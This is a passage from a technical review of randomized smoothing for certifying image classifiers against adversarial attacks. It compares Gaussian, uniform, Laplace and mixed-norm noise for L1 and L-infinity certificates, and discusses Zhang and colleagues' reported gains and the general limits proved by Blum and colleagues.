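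The theorem also holds the volumes of the level sets fixed instead of sigma. The ball has the smallest sigma of all bodies with its volume, so comparing at equal sigma favors the ball. In two dimensions, this reduces the crystal's advantage from 13% to 10%.

A further theorem by Yang and colleagues limits how much noises with crystal level sets can gain from changing how quickly the density falls off from the centre. For such noises of the same average size, measured in the crystal's own norm, g(1/2) has a lower limit, which a noise nearly reaches if it concentrates in a thin shell. For L2 attacks, where the crystal is a ball, Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 comes within 0.016% of that limit.

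There is no comparable theorem for high rho, and Yang and colleagues give no L-infinity radius for crystal noise there, but they computed radii for many other noises with d = 3,072. At high rho, a fatter tail increased the radius if the noise still concentrated around one level set, while noise that did not concentrate gave smaller radii. Among noises that concentrated, the shape of the level set mattered most. For example, noise proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂/λ) has a much fatter tail than the Gaussian, but in the reference setting its radius differs from the Gaussian's by less than 0.1%.

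### L1 attacks, where the matching shape won

In theory, the cube is the best shape against L1 attacks. At volume 1, the growth rate for these attacks is 1 for the cube, 1.65 for the ball in high dimensions, and 2.72 for the cross-polytope. These numbers do not grow with d, so using the ball or cross-polytope instead of the cube raises the growth rate by only a constant factor, even on very large images.

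The formulas of Yang and colleagues give these certified L1 radii at sigma = 0.5:

| rho | Uniform (cube) | Gaussian (sphere) | Laplace (cross-polytope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.38 |

The order at rho = 0.6 matches the theorem's prediction, but at 0.99 it is exactly reversed. Uniform noise falls behind the Gaussian at a rho of about 0.93. At this sigma, uniform noise gives an L1 radius of at most 0.87, even for a network that makes no errors, so larger radii require stronger noise.

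In experiments, uniform noise still won clearly. Laplace noise had been the best known choice for L1 attacks. The table gives certified accuracy for networks trained on noisy images without adversarial training:

| Data and noise | L1 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 14% |
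| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |

To certify an L1 radius of 4.0, uniform noise needs a sigma above 2.3, more than twice the range from black to full brightness. Stability training, which penalises a network when noise changes its output, raised the results for uniform noise at that radius to 28% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues also tested other noises with cubic level sets, whose densities fall off exponentially or as a power of the largest coordinate. After tuning, these matched uniform noise, while noises without cubic level sets did worse. This fits the theory, but Yang and colleagues attribute more of the improvement over Gaussian and Laplace noise to how well their networks learned to classify under uniform noise than to larger radii at equal rho.

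### The L-infinity experiment on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues could not sample from the L-infinity crystal, so they used the sphere as a close substitute. They trained a Wide ResNet, a common convolutional network, with each type of noise at matched values of sigma from 0.15 to 1.5, and up to 3.5 for cubic noise. They certified each image with the usual 100,000 noisy copies and reported the best model at each radius.

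In a plot by Yang and colleagues, noise with spherical level sets (Gaussian) certified more images than noise with cubic (uniform) or cross-polytope (Laplace) level sets. The plot includes one noise for each shape, and its horizontal axis runs to about 20/255.

The radius formula alone settles the comparison with the cube. At sigma = 3.5, the strongest noise in the search, uniform noise certifies a radius of at most 0.7/255 on CIFAR-10, even if the network never makes an error. No network could therefore have given uniform noise any certified accuracy over most of the range of radii compared. The range of noise levels did not disadvantage uniform noise either, since the Gaussian and Laplace models that Yang and colleagues released stop at sigma = 1.25.

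At equal rho, Laplace noise needs a sigma 41% larger than the Gaussian's to certify the same radius. It could still have outperformed Gaussian noise if networks had been much more accurate under Laplace noise, but they were not accurate enough to make up the difference.

Other spherical noises would probably not have changed the result. For any spherical noise, the certified L-infinity radius is the L2 radius divided by √d, so a spherical noise that certifies more images than another against L2 attacks also certifies more against L-infinity attacks. In the L2 experiments on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that spherical noises with exponential or power-law densities matched but did not surpass the Gaussian after tuning. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) had nevertheless called the Gaussian sub-optimal even against L2 attacks.

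### Crystals and noise design since 2020

No one appears to have published a smoothed classifier that uses the L-infinity crystal or a polytope built to approximate it. The crystal is so close to a ball that there is little incentive to try. The theorem does not cover high rho, so an improvement there remains possible in principle.

The closest later work, *UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022), searches for better noise numerically. It certifies a classifier against attacks in any Lp norm under any noise with a continuous density, without a new proof for each case. For a given attack direction, a binary search finds the attack size at which the worst base classifier would change its answer. A second search moves a swarm of candidate directions toward the one where that size is smallest. Certifying an image takes less than ten seconds, and the resulting radii closely match those from the known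 formulas for Gaussian and Laplace noise.

This makes it possible to tune the noise. Hong and colleagues vary the density's parameters and keep the version with the highest score, either retraining the network for each version or changing the noise only at test time. When they retrain, the score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, using the best sigma at each radius. They report that Gaussian noise is not optimal against L2 attacks by their measures.

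This is consistent with the theory of Wulff crystals, because certified accuracy depends on rho as well as on the radius at a given rho. Noise close to the Gaussian, such as a generalized Gaussian with exponent 1.5 or 3, reduces the radius only slightly. If a network classifies slightly better under such noise, the best noise in practice may not be exactly Gaussian. The numerical method would not make the crystal itself easier to use, because the method requires both samples from the noise and values of its density.

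Later researchers have mostly adopted Yang and colleagues' certificates and spherical noises instead of the crystal. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (2024) compares its method with Gaussian, exponential and power-law noise, all with spherical level sets, against L2 attacks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses Yang and colleagues' approach to compute L-infinity radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and calls these radii inherently small. The crystals are now used mainly to explain how noise and norm fit together, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory.

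## How well networks classify under each kind of noise

A noise that certifies a small radius at a given rho could still give better certificates if networks classified better under it, because rho would be higher at the same sigma, or sigma could be larger at the same rho. The theory of Wulff crystals does not cover this possibility, because rho depends on the network and the images as well as on the noise. The results of two experiments from 2020 seem to conflict on whether the shape of the noise affects rho at all.

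### Two findings that seem to conflict

Kumar and colleagues found that at fixed sigma, the exponent of generalized Gaussian noise had almost no effect on rho. They concluded that the variance of the noise determines rho, and that no choice of noise shape would raise rho enough to offset the effect of the dimension.

Yang and colleagues compared Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise at equal sigma on three kinds of network. For a fully connected network (two hidden layers of 2,048 and 512 units), the type of noise made no difference to training or test accuracy. Uniform noise gave much higher accuracy with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and an even larger advantage with a Wide ResNet.

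The obvious suspect is the architecture, but Kumar and colleagues also used a convolutional network, a ResNet-110. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 and found a large difference:

| Sigma | Accuracy, Gaussian noise | Accuracy, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.4% | 86.4% |
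| 1.0 | 45.9% | 75.2% |

The measures differ too. Kumar and colleagues plotted rho for one image per classifier, the one with the median certified radius, while the other two groups reported accuracy over many images. At sigma = 0.12, the median image already has a rho above 0.99, so a better noise could hardly raise it. But the difference in measures cannot explain the results at sigma = 1.0. A network that classifies 75% of images correctly must give the median image a rho above one half, and none of Kumar and colleagues' classifiers did so at that noise level.

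The remaining difference is the range of noises tested. Kumar and colleagues varied the exponent of the generalized Gaussian, but describe no network trained on exactly uniform noise, the limit of that family. Both findings probably hold, with rho barely changing between Laplace noise, Gaussian noise and distributions close to them, but rising substantially at some point between those and the uniform distribution that nobody seems to have located.

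Uniform noise increases rho itself as well as the number of images with rho above one half. Nandi and colleagues report average certified L1 radii, which for uniform noise convert directly into an average rho. At sigma = 1.0, the average rho for correctly classified images is about 0.87 under uniform noise and at most 0.86 under Gaussian noise, even though the uniform average includes many harder images that the Gaussian network gets wrong.

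### Rotating the noise and rotating the images

To find out where the advantage comes from, Yang and colleagues chose a random rotation of the 3,072-dimensional image space and kept it fixed during training and testing. This is not a matter of turning the picture on its side. The rotation replaces every coordinate with a weighted sum of all the others, so a rotated image looks like static. They trained Wide ResNets in two settings:

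- With rotated images and ordinary noise, uniform noise kept an advantage, but a smaller one.
- With ordinary images and rotated noise, the advantage vanished.

They conclude that a good smoothing distribution has to be compatible with both the architecture and the images.

The second result is not very surprising, because after rotation each coordinate of the noise is a weighted sum of thousands of independent uniform draws, which is almost exactly Gaussian. The network was therefore classifying images with effectively Gaussian noise in both cases. The first result is more informative because it shows that a network can make some use of the fixed limit on uniform noise even without any similarity between neighbouring pixels.

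In ordinary photographs, neighbouring pixels often have nearly the same true value, which makes uniform noise much easier to remove than Gaussian noise of the same variance. In a 5 × 5 patch of equal pixels with independent Gaussian noise, averaging the 25 noisy values is the best way to recover the true value. If the noise is uniform, the point halfway between the largest and smallest values has less than half the error of the average. A convolutional network processes small patches and could learn something similar. A fully connected network's first layer adds up pixels from the whole image, and the noise in such sums is approximately Gaussian under either kind of noise. This explanation fits all of Yang and colleagues' results, but they did not test it.

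The higher accuracy and the smaller L-infinity radius under uniform noise may have a common cause. The uniform distribution's sharp edges would help a network recover the original pixel values, and they also help the worst-case base classifier detect a shift. Gaussian noise has the lowest Fisher information at a given sigma, which makes the noise hard to remove and an attack hard to detect.

### Testing on noise the network was not trained on

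In tests by Yang and colleagues, networks were always most accurate when trained on the noise used for certification, so training on a different noise did not avoid the accuracy problem. One alternative they considered was a spherical noise with more of its mass near zero than the Gaussian, which might be easier for a network to remove. They infer that how a network removes noise depends heavily on the properties of the noise it has seen.

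Nandi and colleagues dispute the common advice to train and certify with the same noise. They certified every network with Gaussian noise, but trained some on the sum of a Gaussian and a uniform draw. Others were trained on a wider Gaussian with the same total sigma as that sum, about 1.32 times the sigma used for certification. The table gives plain accuracy, followed by the average certified L2 radius, counting misclassified images as zero.

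| Certification sigma | Trained on the same Gaussian | Trained on a wider Gaussian | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77.6%, 0.429 | 68.0%, 0.391 | 75.2%, 0.450 |
| 0.5 | 64.2%, 0.508 | 56.9%, 0.526 | 61.3%, 0.560 |
| 1.0 | 45.9%, 0.492 | 37.7%, 0.477 | 45.7%, 0.592 |

This qualifies Yang and colleagues' result without contradicting it. They measured only accuracy, and matched training still gives the highest accuracy in every row. But the mixture gives average radii that are 5% to 20% larger, so it must raise rho on images that the network already classifies correctly. Nandi and colleagues attribute this to the mixture's thinner tails, which produce fewer extreme pixel values and make training more stable. The comparison with the wider Gaussian supports the idea that shape matters, because both training noises consist of the certification noise plus an independent extra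 component of equal strength, and only the shape of that component differs.

The noise level can also differ between training and certification. In *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, Hase (2024) examines a small convolutional network trained at sigma = 0.5 and smoothed at several levels. In Nandi and colleagues' experiments, a network trained at sigma = 1.0 did better when certified at 0.8 (47.0% accuracy, average radius 0.531) than at 1.0. A network both trained and certified at 0.84 was more accurate (50.6%) but had a smaller average radius (0.513).

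Any comparison that tests a rival noise on Gaussian-trained networks therefore probably understates the rival's rho. The error should be largest for cubic noise, which a convolutional network handles especially well after training on it, and negligible for noises that affect the network similarly. For example, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, reused one set of base classifiers for spherical noises with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂^η/c), where c sets the width, and varied the exponent η from 1 to 8. Certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.25 stayed between 57.6% and 57.8% on CIFAR-10 and was 59.6% for every exponent on ImageNet.

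With 3,072 coordinates, these noises are almost the same. The length of the noise vector varies around its average by only about 1.8% at η = 1 and 0.6% at η = 8, and its direction is completely random in both cases. The networks were also trained on spherical noise whose length varied by about 20%, so their training already covered these lengths. Shu and colleagues report only L2 radii, but the exponent should matter just as little for the L-infinity radii converted from them.

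### How much extra rho cubic noise would need

The table shows the rho that two noises with cubic level sets would need to certify the same L-infinity radius as the Gaussian on CIFAR-10. All three noises have the same sigma, and the required rho does not depend on its value because every radius scales with sigma.

| Gaussian rho | Rho needed, exponential mechanism | Rho needed, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
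| 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 0.55 | 0.991 | impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.99985 | impossible |
| 0.7 | 0.99999997 | impossible |
| 0.9 | 1 − 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | impossible |

Uniform noise cannot match the Gaussian's radius once the Gaussian's rho exceeds 0.517, because even a network that never makes an error under uniform noise gets only the radius the Gaussian gives at that value. The exponential mechanism has no such limit, but sampling cannot establish a rho above 0.99993, so it can match the Gaussian only on images where the Gaussian's rho is below 0.61. On the other images, even a gain of thirty percentage points in accuracy would not be enough to match the Gaussian.

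Networks tolerate more cubic noise than Gaussian noise, so a fairer test gives cubic noise a larger sigma. Nandi and colleagues argue that comparisons at equal sigma are misleading for this reason, and propose comparing classifiers with equal plain accuracy. In their L1 results at sigma = 0.25, Gaussian noise has a larger average radius than uniform noise (0.430 against 0.331). But uniform noise at sigma = 1.0 gives nearly the same accuracy as Gaussian noise at 0.25 (75.2% and 76.4%), and its average L1 radius is 0.967, more than twice the Gaussian's.

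These measurements also settle the comparison for L-infinity, because rho does not depend on the attack. Only the formula that turns rho into a radius changes. For uniform noise, the two formulas imply that an image's L-infinity radius is between 1 and 1.39 times its L1 radius divided by d. At equal accuracy, the averages are therefore:

| Noise | Plain accuracy | Average L-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
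| Gaussian, sigma = 0.25 | 76.4% | 2.0/255 |
| Uniform, sigma = 1.0 | 75.2% | 0.08/255 to 0.11/255 |

Gaussian noise gives radii 18 to 25 times larger than uniform noise does. The factor would be 52 to 72 at equal sigma, but networks tolerate uniform noise at a higher sigma. Replacing uniform noise with the exponential mechanism, which is almost identical as a network input, would increase each radius by a factor of at most 6.4 at the values of rho that sampling can establish. Even if every correctly classified image reached the highest rho that sampling can certify, the Gaussian radii would still be about twice as large.

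Uniform noise on a cube still does worse than Gaussian noise when the cube is much wider. Converted from L1 to L-infinity in the same way, Yang and colleagues' results for their best uniform-noise models trained only on noisy images imply that at most 18% of CIFAR-10 images have a certified L-infinity radius of 0.46/255. Cohen and colleagues certified 43% at five times that radius with Gaussian noise.

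Against L1 attacks, the same gain in accuracy is enough to give better certified robustness, since the formulas for different noises differ only by moderate factors. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, take this approach further. They replace additive noise with a random threshold for each pixel. The threshold splits the brightness range in two, and the pixel takes the midpoint value of the part that contains it. If the threshold falls above the maximum brightness, the pixel becomes mid-grey and its original value is lost.

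The smoothed probability then changes no faster with L1 distance than under uniform noise, and Levine and Feizi report that the base classifier performs better. The thresholds for different pixels also need not be independent, so the method can compute the probabilities exactly by going through a small set of thresholds. An L1 radius must still be divided by d, the number of input dimensions, to give an L-infinity radius. On CIFAR-10, covering an L-infinity attack of 2/255 requires an L1 radius of about 24.

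### Recent work keeps the noise Gaussian

Since 2023, most efforts to raise rho have changed the network rather than the noise. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024), a paper on certified image quality assessment, describes an early version of the denoising approach. Both denoiser designs in that version, DnCNN and MemNet, raised the smoothed classifier's accuracy significantly. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) builds on denoising with diffusion models. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses the diffusion model itself to compute the class probabilities of a noisy image, without a separate classifier.

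A denoiser trained on Gaussian noise would face the mismatch that Yang and colleagues observed if it were used on uniform noise, though one trained on uniform noise might well recover more of the image. Evaluations also use Gaussian noise. In *RRISE* (2026), which estimates certified radii with a second model, every baseline uses the same base classifier and the same Gaussian pixel noise.

No study appears to report how much of the difference between noises in L-infinity certification comes from rho and how much from the radius formula. Yang and colleagues' L-infinity curves include both effects, since each noise had its own networks. Hong and colleagues' numerical method could also include both when it retrains the network for each candidate noise. Separating the effects would not require new training, because Yang and colleagues have released their CIFAR-10 networks for uniform noise at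 15 levels and for Gaussian and Laplace noise at six. Anyone could measure rho on these networks and apply the L-infinity formulas.

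## Mixed-norm noise: a reported win over the Gaussian

Dinghuai Zhang, Mao Ye and colleagues report in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* that noise they designed beat the Gaussian against L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10, it certified more images than the Gaussian at every radius they tested. At 8/255, it certified 32% of images and the Gaussian certified 25%. Its density combines the L2 and L-infinity norms, so its level sets are neither spheres nor cubes, and its coordinates are not independent.

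### The thin-shell argument

In high dimensions, Gaussian noise almost never lands near the original image. In the reference setting, a noise vector's L2 length is about 27.7 and varies by only 1.3% between draws. As with the exponential mechanism, the growth in volume outweighs the fall in density until far from the centre, so nearly all the noise lies in a thin shell. The slides for *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* compare this shell to a soap bubble.

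Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Gaussian is a poor choice even for L2 attacks. Noisy copies far from the image are hard to classify, which lowers rho. Reducing sigma brings the shell closer, but it also makes the shell thinner, which they expect to hurt robustness. They would prefer noise that gathers near the image, for accuracy, and has a long tail, for robustness. To get it, they multiply the Gaussian density by a negative power of the vector's length:

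‖z‖₂^(−k) × exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2s²)),

where s sets the width and k is at least zero. The new factor cancels part of the growth in volume, so the length R now has a density proportional to R^(d−1−k) × exp(−R²/(2s²)).

This noise still has spherical level sets, so its L2 radius must be divided by √d to cover L-infinity attacks. For those attacks they therefore put the L-infinity norm into the first factor:

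‖z‖∞^(−k) × exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2s²)).

If two noise vectors have the same L2 length, the one whose largest coordinate is smaller has a higher probability density under this mixed-norm noise. This shifts the noise toward the corners of the cube, where all coordinates have the same magnitude. Zhang and colleagues expect this shift to increase the overlap between the original and attacked noise when the attack points toward a corner.

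### The certificate

No simple formula gives the certified radius for this noise, so Zhang and colleagues derive a bound they can compute numerically. Let π₀ be the density of the noise around the original image and π_δ its density after a shift by δ. Among all functions with values between 0 and 1 whose average under π₀ is rho, they look for the one with the lowest average under π_δ. A Lagrange multiplier μ (a price attached to the condition on rho) turns this search into the bound

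max over μ ≥ 0 of [ μ × rho − max over δ of ∫ (μπ₀(z) − π_δ(z))₊ dz ],

where (t)₊ means t if t is positive and zero otherwise. If the bound exceeds one half, no allowed attack can change the answer. For a fixed μ and δ, the worst function equals 1 exactly where μπ₀ is larger than π_δ, which is where the integral comes from. Zhang and colleagues call the first term accuracy and the integral the discrepancy, a measure of how far an attack separates the two densities. When μ = 1, the discrepancy is the total variation distance.

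*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* also proves that this bound is tight, and for Gaussian noise the bound matches the formula of Cohen and colleagues exactly. The bound is therefore a probability-only certificate, like those for the other noises. In the paper's conference reviews, one referee objected that no experiment separates the effect of the new bound from that of the new noise. Since the bound is tight, it cannot improve on a Neyman-Pearson certificate for the same noise, so any gain has to come from the noise.

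The bound still requires the worst attack δ, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it is the corner shift, which changes every coordinate by the full r. Their proof shows that the discrepancy never falls when a single coordinate of the attack grows:

1. Take the region where μπ₀ is at least π_δ. Increasing the attack's first coordinate, δ₁, raises π_δ at points with z₁ > δ₁, which lowers the discrepancy, and reduces π_δ at points with z₁ < δ₁, which raises it.
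2. Reflect each point with z₁ > δ₁ in the plane z₁ = δ₁. Its distance from δ stays the same in both norms, so π_δ stays the same. The point moves no further from the origin, so π₀ stays the same or increases.
3. The reflected point therefore also belongs to the region, and its positive contribution cancels the negative one.

The same holds for every coordinate, so the attacker should push all of them to the limit.

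When δ is known, the discrepancy is the average of (μ − π_δ(z)/π₀(z))₊ over noise vectors drawn from π₀. The procedure estimates this average by sampling, subtracts an allowance for sampling error, and searches a grid for the best μ. It estimates rho from noisy copies as usual. Zhang and colleagues use 100,000 samples and a confidence level of 99.9%.

The allowance grows in proportion to μ, so radii that are large relative to sigma need more samples. For Gaussian noise at rho = 0.99, the best μ is about 15, and the allowance with 100,000 samples is about 0.09, which would shorten the radius by roughly a tenth compared with the exact formula. To certify 8/255 at sigma = 0.5, rho must reach 0.99975 and μ is above 400, so 100,000 samples would certify nothing. At sigma = 1.0, the same radius needs a μ of only about 4.5. The discrepancy does not depend on the image, so one very large sample could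 be used for the whole test set.

### The CIFAR-10 results

Zhang and colleagues used networks released by Cohen and colleagues and by Salman and colleagues rather than training new ones. They certified these networks with both noises and reported the best network at each radius. The last column of the table gives the radius at which the Gaussian reaches the same accuracy as the mixed-norm noise, interpolated from their Gaussian results.

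| L-infinity radius | Gaussian | Mixed-norm | Gaussian reaches the mixed-norm accuracy at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 58% | 60% | below 2/255 |
| 4/255 | 42% | 47% | 3.4/255 |
| 6/255 | 31% | 38% | 4.7/255 |
| 8/255 | 25% | 32% | 5.8/255 |
| 10/255 | 18% | 23% | 8.6/255 |
| 12/255 | 13% | 17% | 10.4/255 |

At radii of 4/255 and above, the gain is equivalent to multiplying each Gaussian radius by between 1.15 and 1.38. The mixed-norm noise also outperformed the Gaussian when Zhang and colleagues plotted results separately for networks trained at sigma = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, especially at large radii.

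The Gaussian baseline is weak at 2/255. Salman and colleagues' results imply about 62% at this radius without extra training data, and they reported 68.2% with it. A referee for *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* pointed to a result of about 63% from Blum and colleagues, in what the referee considered the same setup. So Gaussian smoothing had already done better at this radius than the 60% for mixed-norm noise.

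The baseline's 25% at 8/255 agrees with the results of Salman and colleagues, so a weak baseline does not explain the gain there. The same referee noted that interval bound propagation, which needs no noise, had certified about 32% at 8/255 two years earlier. That result matters to someone choosing a defence but does not affect the comparison between noises.

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues tried both noises against L-infinity attacks and got only trivial results, which they attribute to the dimension. This is odd for the Gaussian, because their L2 results convert to L-infinity in the usual way. Their baseline certifies 29% of images at an L2 radius of 1.5 and 12% at 3.0, and these radii convert to L-infinity radii of just under 1/255 and 2/255.

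### A toy example and a failed variant

Zhang and colleagues compared the noises in a five-dimensional case they could search fully, with a base classifier that is correct exactly when the noisy input lies within 0.65 of the origin. For each family of noise, they searched for the k and width that gave the best trade-off between accuracy and discrepancy. Mixed-norm noise did best, followed by the spherical noise and then a third family with the L-infinity norm in both factors.

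The example is weak evidence about images. Its classifier is right only near the centre, which favours noise concentrated there, whereas a network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images at sigma = 0.5 has learned from inputs about 28 units from the originals. The shape of the noise also matters more in low dimensions than on images, as it does for Wulff crystals.

Zhang and colleagues dropped the family with two L-infinity norms after proving that it fails in high dimensions. They assume that the noise's largest coordinate is typically C × r in size, for a fixed C, so that the noise does not swamp the image. Nearly all the other coordinates then spread evenly below that size, and because there are thousands of them, some come very close to it. Whatever the sign of the largest coordinate, a corner shift almost always pushes some coordinate beyond that size. The density at the shifted point is then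 smaller by a factor that grows exponentially with d. The discrepancy approaches its maximum, μ, and the certificate fails unless rho is almost 1. The exponential mechanism, whose noise has nearly the same shape, also gives tiny radii.

### The reply from Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues examined the thin-shell argument as Zhang and colleagues first posted it, under the title *Filling the Soap Bubbles*. They computed certified radii at d = 3,072 for several noises whose density contains a factor ‖z‖^(−j), which becomes infinite at the origin. They found that at equal sigma this singularity only reduced the radii, and wrote that they "see no evidence" for what they call the soap-bubble hypothesis.

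The exponent j in their cubic noises had little effect on the certified radii against L1 attacks until it was very large. The radii were almost the same at j = 2,972 as at j = 0, but much smaller at j = 3,070, where the noise no longer concentrates around one level set. Noise that often lands close to the image has a very steep density there, so a small shift is easy to detect.

This reply is strong against the general argument, but Yang and colleagues did not test the mixed-norm density, since each noise they examined uses a single norm. The conference version of *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* describes the two projects as concurrent and says that nobody had studied noise mixing the L2 and L-infinity norms for this purpose.

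### Whether the new noise leaves the shell

According to the appendix of *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, the L-infinity experiments used k = 250. Zhang and colleagues also widened the noise to make up for the inward pull of the new factor, setting

s = sigma × √((d − 1)/(d − 1 − k)),

where sigma is the noise level on which the network was trained. With k = 250, s is 4% larger than sigma, and the root mean square noise per coordinate comes out equal to the Gaussian's to within 0.01%. The comparison is therefore at equal sigma, as it should be.

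But this also means that the experiment did not move any noise closer to the image. The typical length of the noise vector is the same as before, and it varies by 1.33% between draws instead of 1.28%. The bubble around the image is still as empty, so the higher accuracy did not come from the mechanism that motivated the design.

The largest coordinate typically has a magnitude of 3.7 times sigma for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, but about 2.6 times sigma for mixed-norm noise with k = 250. The mixed-norm noise looks much like Gaussian noise with the tails cut off, which removes the 25 or so most extreme of the 3,072 values.

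A referee asked whether Zhang and colleagues had picked the best k for each radius, which would have guaranteed at least a tie with the Gaussian. The appendix gives a single value, k = 250, for all L-infinity results, so they did not pick k separately for each radius. It does not explain this choice, and it compares different values only for L2 attacks.

### Why the known limits leave room for a constant factor

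Several groups had proved by then that certified L-infinity radii must shrink as 1/√d. A gain of 15 to 38% at a fixed d is consistent with these theorems, which allow a better constant. One referee drew the same conclusion and expected the improvement to be a small constant factor.

A much sharper limit applies to this particular noise and leaves no such room. It comes from the base classifier that labels an image by the sum of its coordinates. Flipping the sign of any coordinate leaves the mixed-norm density unchanged, so the coordinates are uncorrelated and their sum has standard deviation sigma√d. Because no coordinate is large enough to dominate the sum, the sum is very close to Gaussian, so this classifier loses its majority under a corner shift equal to the Gaussian's certified radius. At equal sigma and rho, no probability-only certificate for mixed-norm noise can therefore exceed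 the Gaussian's by more than a negligible amount.

The certified radius should be smaller, because cutting off the tails creates an edge. As with cubic noise, a base classifier can use the midrange of the coordinates. With k = 250, an approximate calculation shows that such a classifier loses its majority at about half the Gaussian's radius when rho = 0.6 and about three quarters of that radius when rho = 0.9. At rho = 0.99, the midrange and the sum are about equally sensitive, and a classifier that combines them would lower the limit to roughly two thirds of that radius.

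### What could account for the reported gain

If the radius formula cannot favour mixed-norm noise, the networks would have to classify much better under it. To match the table at 8/255, an image that the Gaussian certifies up to 5.8/255 would need a radius of 8/255. This requires rho to rise from 0.90 to at least 0.96 at sigma = 1.0, and the error probability to fall from 0.6% to 0.025% at sigma = 0.5.

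That seems unlikely for two noises that differ so little. The networks had also trained on Gaussian noise, and networks usually classify best under the noise they trained on. One referee asked whether Zhang and colleagues had trained new networks on their noise and suggested combining that noise with adversarial training. The networks that Salman and colleagues released did include adversarial training, but with Gaussian noise.

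The paper's L2 results are puzzling in the same way. With k = 500, spherical noise certified between one and three percentage points more CIFAR-10 images than the Gaussian at every L2 radius. Another referee pointed out that this conflicts with Yang and colleagues, who found that such noises only match the Gaussian after tuning. The referee who had asked about new networks doubted whether gains of about one point were statistically significant. The comparison of different exponents shows larger changes:

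| L2 radius | Gaussian | k = 100 | k = 500 | k = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 60% | 61% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 43% | 46% | 41% |
| 1.0 | 23% | 23% | 25% | 24% |
| 1.75 | 12% | 12% | 14% | 15% |

After the rescaling, these columns should be nearly identical. Even with k = 2,000, the noise vector has the same typical length as under the Gaussian, and its length varies by only about 2%. The certified L2 radius at a given rho differs by well under 1%. Shu and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between spherical noises that vary over a similar range.

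The sampler might explain the reported win. The appendix of *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* says the noise comes from rejection sampling, which draws candidates from a simpler distribution and keeps some of them, but it does not name that distribution. The obvious choice for mixed-norm noise would be the spherical noise with the same k, but with 3,072 coordinates the sampler would then keep fewer than one candidate in 10¹⁰⁰. Exact sampling is possible by drawing the size of the largest coordinate from its one-dimensional distribution, assigning it to a random position with a random sign, and drawing the remaining coordinates from a Gaussian cut off at that size.

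If the samples came from a distribution slightly different from π₀, the estimated discrepancy would be wrong, and the certificate could overstate robustness. Averaging π_δ(z)/π₀(z) over the samples would reveal this, because the average must equal 1 when they come from π₀. The other quantity to measure is rho for the same networks under both noises. If the two values were nearly equal, the reported advantage could not be real.

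## Limits that hold for every noise distribution

The argument against mixed-norm noise depends on properties of that density. In 2020, Blum et al. and Yang et al. proved limits that apply to any noise distribution. Kumar et al. proved theirs mainly for noise with independent coordinates, and the bound from Zheng et al. concerns a stricter notion of robustness. All these results imply that at a fixed noise level, the L-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, so no noise can scale better than the Gaussian. They constrain the constant in front of 1/√d much less tightly, and on a fixed data set like CIFAR-10, which noise certifies more depends on that constant.

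### From robustness to total variation

Blum and colleagues state the guarantee in terms of the score gap, which is the probability of the most likely class minus that of the runner-up. With two classes, the gap is 2 × rho − 1, so a gap of 0.5 means rho is 0.75.

Suppose a noise distribution protects every base classifier against all attacks of radius r, at every image where the gap exceeds some value γ. Then the total variation distance between the distribution and a copy shifted by any such attack is at most γ. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same region. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

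To prove this, Blum and colleagues construct a base classifier that fails when the distance is larger than γ. In that case, some region S has probability b after the attack and more than b + γ before it. The base classifier answers at random, returning the correct class with probability 1 − b/2 inside S and 1/2 − b/2 outside. If S has probability P, the correct class has a total probability of

1/2 + (P − b)/2.

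Before the attack, this is more than 1/2 + γ/2, so the gap exceeds γ and the guarantee should apply. After the attack, P equals b and the two classes tie, so the answer can change.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. To be sure that images with a gap above γ are safe, Blum and colleagues require a total variation distance of at most γ/2.

### Perpendicular corners

The next step is to show that noise must be wide if a shift is to change it so little. Consider an attack of L2 length a, and look only at the component of the noise in the direction of the attack. The attack moves this component by a, and two arguments limit how narrow its distribution can be:

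- If the component were nearly always smaller than a/2 in size, the original and shifted noise would hardly overlap, and the total variation distance would be close to 1. Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a lower bound of a²(1 − γ)/8 on the mean square.
- No interval of length a can hold more than a share γ of the probability. To see why, divide the whole line into such intervals. From one interval to the next, the probability rises or falls, and all the rises together cannot exceed the total variation distance. Intervals far from the centre hold almost nothing, so no interval can hold more than γ. The noise must therefore spread over at least 1/γ intervals.

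Blum and colleagues combine the two into a single lower bound on the mean square, a²/200 × (1 − γ)/γ².

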